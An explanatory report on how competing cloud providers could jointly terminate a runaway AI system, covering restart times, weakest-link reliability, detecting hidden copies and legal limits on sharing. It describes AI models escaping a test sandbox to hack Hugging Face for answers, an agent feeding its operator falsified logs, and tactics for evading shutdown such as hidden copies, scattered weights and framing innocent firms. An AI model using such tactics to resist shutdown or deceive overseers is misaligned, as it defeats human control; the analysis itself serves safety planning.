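# Coordinating simultaneous compute termination across competing cloud providers

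## What would it mean for rival cloud providers to cut off one AI system together?

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A customer opens an account with a company that runs data centers, pays for the machines it uses and puts its own software on them. Large AI systems depend heavily on rented computers because few AI companies own enough of the specialized chips needed to train and serve them. Here, a provider is any company that rents out computing capacity on which an AI system can run. Account termination means that a provider ends a customer's access to its computers and stops whatever is running on them.

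A cloud provider can terminate only what runs on its own machines, so stopping an AI system that runs on several providers' machines requires each of them to act. Coordinated termination means that several providers terminate the accounts behind one AI system within an agreed time window. Because the providers are competitors, an agreement among them to drop a customer raises legal questions that a single company's decision does not. Any of them may also be a holdout, a provider that refuses, delays or cannot be reached when the others act.

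### Who rents computing to whom

A few very large providers, called hyperscalers, dominate the cloud business. The best known are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Many smaller companies, called GPU clouds, mainly rent out AI chips, the most common of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers, the companies that train AI models, are among the biggest customers of both. A developer may own few or none of the computers its model runs on.

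*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reviews the prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in October 2026 ahead of its stock market listing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers, and all three also compete with it, hold investments in it and buy its products. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first and might learn about its business from what it rents. If one of them had to cut off Claude, it would be removing a competitor's product and damaging its own investment.

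SpaceX is in a similar position, since it trains its own Grok models and rents spare capacity to Anthropic. Under the terms in SpaceX's listing document, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the contracts on 90 days' notice. That is suitable for an orderly commercial exit, but SpaceX would need some other right to cut Anthropic off in an emergency.

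### Why one system sits with several providers

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer their models through more than one cloud. When Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it would take up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, it described Claude as the only frontier model available to customers on all three of the largest cloud platforms. OpenAI was more closely tied to Microsoft until the two companies amended their contract on April 27, 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure in most circumstances, but OpenAI can now serve all of them to customers on any cloud. Soon afterward, OpenAI was preparing to offer its models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Joins Amazon Bedrock After New Agreement With Microsoft*.

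A model can therefore run on a cloud in two ways. The developer may rent machines and serve the model to its own users, or the cloud may offer the model to the cloud's customers, as Amazon does on Bedrock, where more than 100,000 customers run Claude. Closing the developer's own account would stop the first kind of use but not necessarily the second, where the accounts belong to the cloud's customers.

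Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to spread their work across different chips and clouds. Anthropic says that running Claude on several kinds of chip lets it match each job to suitable hardware and gives customers greater resilience. It has also built software that assigns work to chips across its different clouds. According to Forlini, this software lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. Less dependence on one supplier also makes a cut-off by that supplier less effective.

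The list of suppliers also changes quickly. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic signed a six-year contract in August 2026 with Volta, a startup that had just opened. In November, the analyst Nick Patience read the amended prospectus and found a $34.9 billion contract with the GPU cloud Lambda that Anthropic could cancel because Lambda had missed a lease deadline. He also found a contract worth up to $44.6 billion with another GPU cloud, Nscale, that depended on financing nobody had yet found. Hyperscalers own most of the capacity, but anyone keeping an emergency contact list for this one developer would have had to revise it several times in 2026.

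### Three situations that call for different people

How hard coordinated termination would be depends mainly on who knows where the system is running.

In the developer-run case, a developer serves its own model from several providers. Ordinarily it could shut the model down everywhere by itself, but here its managers refuse or it has lost the means, so only the providers can act. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself over many steps) might take over the administrative accounts the developer uses to manage its service on two hyperscalers and a GPU cloud, and lock the staff out. The developer knows where the system runs. This is the easiest of the three cases for the providers because each knows that the developer is its customer and has a contract with it.

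In the customer-run case, a customer loses control of a licensed or openly released model that it runs. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, gives a detailed example. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so no complete inventory of its access exists. It also feeds the firm falsified logs, and the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

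The developer in this scenario cannot stop the agent, because its license governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The firm knows where it rents, and the data center operator knows the firm, though perhaps not what the firm is running. If the model were openly released, the developer might not know that the firm exists. Colgan and colleagues place their agent in a single data center. If the firm had also rented from two GPU clouds, three companies would have had to act, and only the deceived firm could have told them about each other.

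The worst case is when hidden copies of the system run on accounts that neither the developer nor the provider knows belong to it. An agent might open accounts at three small GPU clouds under invented company names and start a copy of itself on each. Each provider would see a new customer paying its bills. Nobody has a full list of locations, and the developer can stop only the copies it runs itself.

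### The July 2026 incident

No public event has fully matched the hidden-copy case, but one in July 2026 came close enough to change the political discussion. On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion, and that staff had removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement. They did not yet know which model was behind the intrusion.

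On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including one it never meant to release, had been taking an internal test of hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models had got out of their isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal security alert on July 19 set off an investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs. On July 20 it connected the activity to Hugging Face and notified the company. It also quarantined the weights (the numerical file that makes up a trained model) of the model mainly responsible.

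Hugging Face removed the agent from its systems, which it could do without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI stopped the models themselves, which no other company could do. OpenAI discovered the link four days after Hugging Face's public announcement. By comparison, the agent had carried out roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days, according to Hugging Face's timeline as summarized in the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

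The agents had also reached beyond these two companies. OpenAI found that they had used four accounts on four outside services, one as a relay and another to store data, and it was contacting the owners of those services directly. The agents had also gained a foothold in an application that a customer was running on Modal, another AI cloud. OpenAI therefore had to work out afterwards which outside accounts an AI system had been using and tell each company separately, as in the hidden-copy case but on a smaller scale. Because the models were running in OpenAI's own research environment, ending the test runs stopped the activity at its source. That would not have worked if independent copies had been running on the outside accounts.

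The disclosure made shutdown a political issue within days. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* reported on the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their models. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. IST also counted similar but smaller incidents in tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

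By September the debate had moved on to whether such a switch could exist. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall put the question to Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND. Vermeer thought a local cut-off was technically trivial, a matter of unplugging a cable, and could be enough for the incidents seen so far. He thought a global cut-off was almost impossible. Capacity rented from several competing companies falls somewhere between the two, because the machines are in known buildings with known owners, but no single owner can unplug them all.

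### Which responses need several companies

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system on six levels, from mildest to bluntest. They focus on cutting electrical power, which they rank last because it is the least precise and most costly. The first four columns below follow their ranking, and the last extends it to a system hosted by several providers.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail | With several providers |
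|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the customer deploying the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | Each sees only its own part |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about | Every provider with an account must act |
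| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure outside the developer's control | Developer alone, for the copies it controls |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Every operator must act |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, the operator of a shared data center | One missed network path is enough, and legal powers are untested or a poor fit | Many companies, even for one site |
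| 6 | Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent has computers abroad | A separate cut for every site |

Account termination belongs around rungs 2 and 4. Like rung 2, it can be done through the provider's own software, without sending anyone to a building. Like rung 4, it stops the computing itself, but it can do so without affecting the data center's other tenants. One company can cut off a system that runs on a single cloud, but if the system runs on four clouds, all four companies must act. Rungs 2 and 4 then have the weakness that Colgan and colleagues see in rung 5, where success depends on reaching every private party and one omission can undo the rest.

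They also warn against treating the failures as independent, because a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out. They acknowledge that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. This limit applies at least as strongly to account termination, since a new cloud account is easier to get than a new building.

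Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguish several levels at which someone could intervene, from chips and buildings up to networks and software. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with the technical control to carry out a shutdown, who may not include the developer. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. An infrastructure owner, for example, might disconnect one chip or a whole data center. If an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, they expect the response to combine broader measures with more coordination. Whoever gives the order would first have to establish where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them. A developer could answer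 these questions quickly for its own service but might be unable to answer any of them for a customer's agent.

### The nearest thing to a multi-cloud cut-off

No account of the 2026 incidents describes rival providers jointly terminating an AI system. This could have happened without publicity, but there is no known example to learn from. However, in June 2026, two models were withdrawn from three hyperscalers on a government's order.

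On June 12, Anthropic received a US directive barring all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used its export control powers to issue the order, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, a finding the company thought too minor to justify a recall. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

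AWS posted a notice about four hours after the order arrived. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of that notice on an outage-tracking site, explains that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access to the two models for all users in all regions. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic then promised to restore Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry as quickly as possible, which implies that all three had stopped offering it.

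The episode shows that several hyperscalers can withdraw a model at short notice when its developer wants them to. They closed no accounts, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. They did not need to consult one another, because Anthropic had a contract with each and could make the same request to all. A firm that had lost control of a licensed model might be able to do the same with its own providers, once it realized something was wrong. In the hidden-copy case, however, nobody knows which providers to ask.

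## Does the shutdown fail if one provider is late or refuses?

Suppose three providers host an AI system and all receive a warning about it. Two terminate its accounts at once, and the third does nothing. This may remove most of the danger, or it may achieve almost nothing because the system keeps running on the third provider's machines and rebuilds itself from there. The outcome depends on whether and how quickly the system can move, and on how much harm it can do with the computers it has left.

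### Weakest links and sums

Stopping a dangerous AI system is what economists call a public good, because it benefits everyone, including providers that refuse to help. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the result, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

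To apply this to termination, let xᵢ be the share of the system's machines at provider i that the provider shuts off in time, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Under the weakest-link rule, the success of the whole attempt is

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

so a single provider at 0 brings the result to 0. Under the sum rule, X is the total computing capacity removed, and a provider that hosts a tenth of the system can spoil at most a tenth of the result.

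Many situations lie between the two. In a correction published under the same title, Hirshleifer (1985) modeled them as a weighted sum of the contributions, ranked from smallest to largest. Equal weights give the sum rule, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives the weakest-link rule. With three providers and illustrative weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two full terminations and one refusal score 0.4 out of 1, compared with 0.67 under equal weights and 0 under the weakest-link rule.

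The developer-run case follows the sum rule as long as the model stays where it is. Each provider that terminates takes part of the service offline, and the harm falls roughly in proportion to the capacity lost. But an agent that has taken over the developer's administrative accounts may also control the software that assigns work across clouds. It could then shift its work to whichever provider has not yet acted, which would move the case toward the weakest-link rule.

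The customer-run case usually starts closer to that rule. An agent that has broken into a few hundred organizations can keep using its stolen credentials as long as one copy is running. The hidden-copy case is almost a pure weakest-link problem, and nobody knows how many providers are involved. A provider that nobody has warned can't help, even if it would have been willing to. The companies that fought the Conficker computer worm in 2009 had a similar problem, because its controllers needed only one working internet address to send it new instructions.

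One advantage of the weakest-link rule is that it should make free riding (leaving the work to others) rarer, because a member who shirks also spoils the result for itself. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in experiments where participants moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it. A provider that knows it is the last remaining host therefore has more reason to act than one that hosts a twentieth of a system governed by the sum rule.

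In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applied the same rules to computer reliability. In his model, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable a weakest-link system is, and nobody gains by making more effort than that participant. If everyone chooses at the same time, many outcomes are stable, including one where nobody does anything because each expects the others to do nothing. If participants choose in turn and can see earlier choices, only the best of these outcomes remains stable.

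This is a reason for cloud providers to make visible commitments one after another, well before any emergency. But they should terminate compute as close to simultaneously as possible, because the first termination may alert the system.

### The odds that everyone acts in time

If each of n providers acts in time with probability p, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them act in time is pⁿ, which falls quickly as providers are added.

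| Providers | Each 90% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 8 | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

With 20 providers that are each 95% reliable, 19 would act on average. Under the sum rule that is a good result, but under the weakest-link rule the attempt fails about 64% of the time. For a 95% chance that all 20 act, each would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

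Real providers would not be equally reliable, so the chance of complete success is the product of each provider's chance of success. If two hyperscalers each have a 99% chance and a GPU cloud has a 60% chance, the overall chance is about 59%. Making both hyperscalers perfect would raise it only to 60%, but improving the GPU cloud to 90% would raise it to 88%. Money spent on emergency readiness would therefore do the most good at the least prepared provider, which may also be the least able to pay for it.

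Independence between providers is a strong assumption, and a common order can make a joint shutdown more likely by removing it. Suppose a valid order has a 95% chance of reaching every provider, and all of them comply whenever it arrives. Each provider is still 95% reliable, but the chance that all of them act is also 95%, whether there are three or twenty. The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models was somewhat similar, since it began with a single government order.

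A shared point of failure makes a joint shutdown less likely. If three providers rely on one warning system, and there is a 10% chance that the AI system has disabled it, the probability that all three shut down in time falls from 86% to about 77%. Colgan and colleagues warn that an adversarial system would try to cause such failures. The *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), already allows for this in ordinary hacking. It recommends that US government agencies notify the users of compromised computers by phone rather than email and manage security systems separately from the rest of the network.

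The pⁿ calculation also assumes that the hosts are chosen by chance. A system that can choose where to run may look for the provider that answers abuse reports most slowly. Reliability figures based on ordinary customers would then be too high.

### How late is too late

A willing provider may still act too late. When the system can react, coordinated termination works only if the shut-off gap is shorter than the restart time. The shut-off gap is the time between the first provider's termination and the last one's. The restart time is how long the system needs, after losing some computers, to resume on others outside the group of terminating providers. Moving to another provider in the group helps the system only until that provider acts too.

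Suppose provider A terminates at 0 minutes, B at 20 minutes and C at 6 hours, and the system's restart time is 2 hours. The shut-off gap is 6 hours, and the system is running elsewhere within 2 hours, four hours before C acts. If A and B were the only hosts, the gap would be 20 minutes and the attempt could succeed. With C involved, either C has to act within 2 hours or A and B have to wait until C is nearly ready.

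The shutdown can still fail if this condition is met. A copy may already be running with a provider nobody has identified, or the system may learn of the plan before the first termination, perhaps by reading the developer's email, and use the extra time to prepare. The condition does not apply to a system that makes no attempt to escape. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where an AI system works against the response, from accidental loss of control, where for example many automated systems interact too fast for people to supervise. In an accidental case, a late provider prolongs the harm but does not give the system a chance to escape.

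Restarting a model on new computers involves getting the machines, copying the weights onto them and loading the weights into the chips' memory. Loading is fast. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured start-up from a machine's own disk at about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), 160 seconds at around 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion.

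Copying takes longer for the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released openly in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes how this GPU cloud got the model running the day after its release. Four rented machines that cost $64 an hour downloaded the weights in parallel in about 32 minutes, and the model was ready for requests 11 minutes after launch, for a total of about 43 minutes. A system that had already stored its weights with the new provider would need only the 11 minutes.

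Production services recover faster still when they keep their machines. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, counted 5,762 restarts over 18 weeks on an NVIDIA cluster, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. Their method, which keeps a second copy of the serving software ready on the same chips, cut this to under 7 seconds. Neither figure is a restart time in the sense used here, because account termination takes the machines away, but both show that loading the model would not delay the system for long.

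Opening an account, passing identity checks and finding free machines could easily take longer than the 43 minutes. Providers can also slow these steps down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests strong identity checks at cloud providers as one way to keep a rogue system from spreading. A system that has to start from nothing could plausibly take 2 hours to restart. One with accounts and weights already in place would more realistically take a quarter of an hour, so providers would have to act within minutes of each other.

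### When it pays to wait

If provider C cannot act for six hours, A and B have to decide whether to wait. Security teams face the same choice when they find a hacker in a network. CISA advises them to learn as much as possible about the hacker before acting, to avoid "tipping off" someone who could then change methods. It also advises them to weigh the risk of leaving the hacker in place.

The choice can be written as a rule. Waiting pays if

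hourly harm × delay < fall in escape probability × loss from escape

Hourly harm means the harm per hour that an immediate termination by A and B would have prevented. Suppose A and B wait five hours and so act one hour before C, within the 2-hour restart time. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that hourly harm is $2 million, that waiting lowers the chance of escape from 30% to 10%, and that an escape would cost $1 billion. Waiting then costs $10 million and avoids an expected loss of $200 million, so A and B should wait.

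With these figures, small errors would not change the decision. Waiting would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of escape by only 2 percentage points. It would no longer be worthwhile if the loss from escape were below $50 million, or if the hourly harm were above $40 million. The harm from an agent that was disrupting hospitals might well exceed that hourly figure, and many people would reject a calculation that put a price on harm to patients.

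The fall in escape probability is the hardest number to estimate because there are no past cases to base it on. The estimate must also account for the risks of waiting. During the five hours, the system might copy itself to another provider or notice the preparations, and C might fail to act at the end. If these risks added 20 percentage points to the chance of escape, waiting would cost $10 million without making escape less likely.

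Some measures could reduce the harm from waiting. One that CISA lists is redirecting an intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment where staff can watch what it does. A provider might do something similar with an AI system's network traffic, or quietly stop the system's accounts from renting more machines, though a capable system might notice either measure.

### When one holdout is not enough to save the system

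A provider that is late or refuses causes the shutdown to fail only if it can keep a dangerous version of the system running. This is often possible, but there are several exceptions.

The holdout may have too few chips to run a large model at all. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the vLLM project, which develops a widely used program for serving models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on one machine with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips. It needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s, and the GPU cloud Lambda spread one copy over all 16 chips of two linked B200 machines. Hyperstack needed 32 of the older H100s, because the model has to divide evenly among the chips and 16 H100s do not have enough memory. In that setup, a holdout with 24 H100s could not run even one copy.

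This is weak protection, however, because 16 or 32 chips is a small order for most GPU clouds, and many capable models need fewer. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, runs in compressed form on a single machine, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. Colgan and colleagues note that serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host a runaway system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have produced it.

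The capacity argument is stronger for a large public service. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for running Kimi K3 in production, according to the hosting company Northflank. Operators keep spare machines for failures, but Saereesitthipitak and colleagues note that under sustained load the remaining machines may be unable to absorb the extra traffic, so some requests go unanswered. A holdout with little spare capacity could therefore keep only part of the service running.

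The system may also be unable to move. An agent that reaches its model through the developer's online service has no copy of the weights, so it stops when the developer stops the model. OpenAI's agents were in this position in the July 2026 incident. A provider that hosts only such an agent's files or tools cannot keep it running by refusing to act. If the weights are on the holdout's machines but the system cannot copy them elsewhere, only the part the holdout hosts survives. These limits give much less protection if the model was openly released, since anyone who can rent enough chips can download it again.

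Finally, the remaining capacity may be too small to do much harm. In Lambda's test, 16 B200 chips running Kimi K3 handled 32 requests at a time and produced about 9 tokens (word fragments) a second for each. If a system had been running 100 such copies on 1,600 chips and a holdout provider left it with one copy, its output would fall by 99%. A fraud campaign that depended on thousands of simultaneous conversations would nearly stop.

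Other kinds of harm need much less computing. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario could work through its few hundred victims one after another, and it might need only one copy to open new accounts and start growing again. In the formula for intermediate cases, the weights should be nearly equal when the harm needs a lot of computing, and nearly all the weight should go to the least cooperative provider when it needs little. Responders would therefore need at least a rough idea of what the system was doing to tell how much a refusal mattered.

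Gruetzemacher does not require the first stage of a response to destroy the system completely. The system may survive containment as long as it can no longer operate freely, but responders must then eliminate it before they relax the restrictions. By this standard, a shutdown that leaves one closely watched copy at a holdout provider could count as a success for now, unless the provider also refuses to limit what that copy can do.

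### Systems that have already spread

All of this assumes that the system is running on rented machines in data centers. Barnett and colleagues call shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" under that condition, although they are considering a government with the authority to order it. They think shutdown would be much harder if the system had spread widely to personal computers, and are unsure whether it would be technically possible. For that case, they list options for further research that include cutting parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses. Finding all the copies might be effectively impossible, and even perfect cooperation among cloud providers would remove only some of them.

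Gruetzemacher describes how a system might reach that point. During a short "self-exfiltration window", a capable system has begun to operate independently but has not yet set up redundant copies, and still depends on computers that people can identify. Coordinated termination is best suited to this period. The other extreme is a swarm of less capable agents that copy themselves across clouds, home computers and other devices, and are collectively hard to eradicate. Shutting down cloud regions works only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and Gruetzemacher warns that they would have to check this assumption.

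Gruetzemacher also doubts that responders would often need to restrict just two or three data centers, and expects the number to jump from one to a great many. If so, the three-provider examples above would be rare. This expectation may be right for a system that spreads by itself, but it is less convincing for one run by a developer, because commercial contracts place models with a handful of providers before anything goes wrong.

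A successful termination might not be final. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI system splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When the restrictions seem to be easing, the program reassembles the system. It would run slowly at first but could try to rent faster computers. Providers that had terminated the original accounts would then have to recognize the system under a different customer's name.

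## How would providers find out that they host the same system and warn each other?

Each provider sees only its own customers, so it cannot tell from its records where else a system is running. If neither the developer nor the customer can supply a list of hosts, someone has to compare the competing providers' records before the system can restart elsewhere. There may be hours to do this, or only minutes.

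### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how cloud providers could help governments oversee AI. It describes four roles for providers: protecting AI systems from theft and attack, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules. The researchers interviewed six providers and studied the privacy policies of large and small ones to judge which roles were practical. The table summarizes their findings on what providers can see about a customer.

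| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet (IP) addresses, login times | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of a group of machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
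| Measurements of single machines | How hard each chip and its memory are working | At some providers | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Content | Code and data | Normally not, by design | No need to |

Providers routinely close accounts, which Heim and colleagues rated as highly feasible. They thought providers could not yet single out a particular model without looking at customers' code or data. A GPU cloud could therefore carry out a request to close a specific account, but not a request to stop every copy of a particular model. A useful warning has to name the account or include some detail that the recipient can look up in its own records.

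Chip use and power use give some idea of what a customer is doing. Training a very large model, for example, keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy but involves little internet traffic. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on such measurements told apart AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They warn that real data centers are more varied than the experiments, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high.

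Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers who rent AI chips, and one of them is the dangerous system. A test that catches the system 95% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about 500 innocent customers, so only about one in 500 flagged accounts would be the dangerous system's.

A real search would probably do worse, because these measurements indicate the kind of work but not its purpose. A rogue agent and a customer-service chatbot that both run Kimi K3 could look much the same. The paper's methods are also designed only for the very largest workloads, whereas a copy of Kimi K3 can run on 16 or 32 chips.

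Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing", which processes data in a sealed part of the chip, might one day let customers prove what they are running without revealing their data. Such proof could reassure providers about honest customers, but a hidden copy of the system would have no reason to offer it.

### Which details could providers match?

When the developer runs the system itself, its staff can normally list its accounts. If its managers refuse to help, each provider can still find the developer among its own customers, and public filings may name the other large suppliers. The main risk is cutting off too much, because the same accounts may run the developer's other models or hold its customers' data. A search for the developer's name would also miss people who use the model through a service such as Amazon Bedrock.

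In the customer-run case, somebody must first identify the firm. Other providers could then use its legal name, tax number and payment details to find its accounts. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent creates new credentials under the firm's existing billing relationship, so these would still lead back to the firm. The search could fail if the firm rents through a subsidiary or a reseller, whose name would appear on the account instead. It could also wrongly match a company with a similar name. Even a correct match might include machines that run the firm's website or payroll.

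Hidden copies run under invented names, so providers have to rely on traces that the system leaves by accident. It might pay for several accounts with the same card, log in to them from the same IP address or open them with the same phone number. It might also use the same cryptographic key to log in to all its rented machines. Another clue could be an account opened at one GPU cloud minutes after a different GPU cloud closed a suspicious one.

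The July 2026 incident shows how such a match can happen. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account that the agents had used on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation.

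These details linked the two investigations within a day of OpenAI's internal alert. However, OpenAI could look inside the files, which a cloud provider normally cannot do with its customers' data. The two companies had also been in contact three days earlier without realizing they had anything to compare.

The same incident shows how a match could lead providers to the wrong customer. The outside account belonged to a real user whose credentials had leaked onto the internet. The agents also relayed traffic through the Modal customer's application that they had broken into. If the companies involved had closed every account they could link to the intrusion, they would have cut off two victims. A more calculating system could deliberately direct suspicion at an innocent company by paying with a card stolen from it.

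### How much a match proves

The weight of a match depends on how rare the shared detail is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if it is the same system ÷ chance of a match if it is not)

In the earlier example of a provider with 10,000 customers, the odds that a given account belongs to the system are about 1 to 10,000 before any match. Suppose that an account belonging to the system has a 50% chance of sharing a payment card with an account already known to be the system's, and that an unrelated account has a 1 in 100,000 chance. A shared card then multiplies the odds by 50,000, to about 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%.

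A shared login address is much weaker evidence if it belongs to a commercial privacy service with many users. If 1% of unrelated customers also use that address, a match multiplies the odds by only 50 and leaves a probability of about 0.5%. If the card also matches, and the two matches are independent, the probability rises to about 99.6%.

The two matches may well not be independent. A reseller might use one card and one office connection for hundreds of clients, in which case the second match would add almost no evidence. The figures here are invented, and providers would have to measure how often such matches occur among their ordinary customers, which they could do before an emergency.

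### Would stricter identity checks help?

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues saw this as the beginning of an oversight scheme and recommended extending it to domestic customers who use very large amounts of computing power.

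The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. By then, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the AI order that was the basis for the reporting requirement, though the identity checks were also based on a 2021 order about foreign hackers.

Even if the rule took effect as proposed, it would do little about hidden copies. An agent could present itself as an American company, and the rule would not require providers to compare their customers with those of other providers. For the few customers who rent enough machines to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest the thorough checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's real owners. A provider is unlikely to run such checks on a customer who rents 16 chips.

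Customers can also evade such checks by splitting up their work. Heim and colleagues expected some AI customers to do this, much as money launderers break a large transfer into small ones to stay below the amount that a bank must report. They recommended that providers report in a standard form so that regulators could combine the records and notice work divided among several companies. Combined monthly reports would help with oversight over months but would come far too late for a shutdown.

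### What providers may tell each other

Providers already exchange some customer records with other companies to prevent fraud, as Heim and colleagues note. The policies behind these exchanges might also cover an agent that opens accounts under invented company names. They are harder to apply to the firm in the customer-run case, because it gave its real name and is paying its bills.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally prohibits cloud companies from disclosing the content that customers store with them, but it lets them give account records, such as names and login addresses, to other private parties. An exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury lets them disclose content to the government, but not to a rival cloud. The European Union's data protection law restricts sharing information about identifiable people, though it recognizes preventing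 fraud and protecting networks as legitimate reasons for sharing it.

Another US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, allows companies to exchange technical signs of a cyberattack and protects them from some lawsuits for doing so. It also contains an antitrust exemption. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), the act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. While it is in force, it should cover a warning about an agent that is breaking into hospitals. It is less clear whether it covers a warning about a copy that is running on a rented machine but has attacked nobody.

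Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, because a provider could use a list of a competitor's customers, and the capacity each one rents, to win their business. Providers could limit the exposure by sending each other the details of one suspicious account to look up, rather than pooling their customer lists. Each warning would then expose only one customer, though that customer might be innocent.

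If they had to compare whole lists, they could use a cryptographic method called private set intersection. In one version, providers A and B choose secret numbers a and b and convert each identifier x, such as a phone number, into a number H(x). A raises its entries to the power a, and B raises its entries to the power b. They then exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to the other's entries. Because

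(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ

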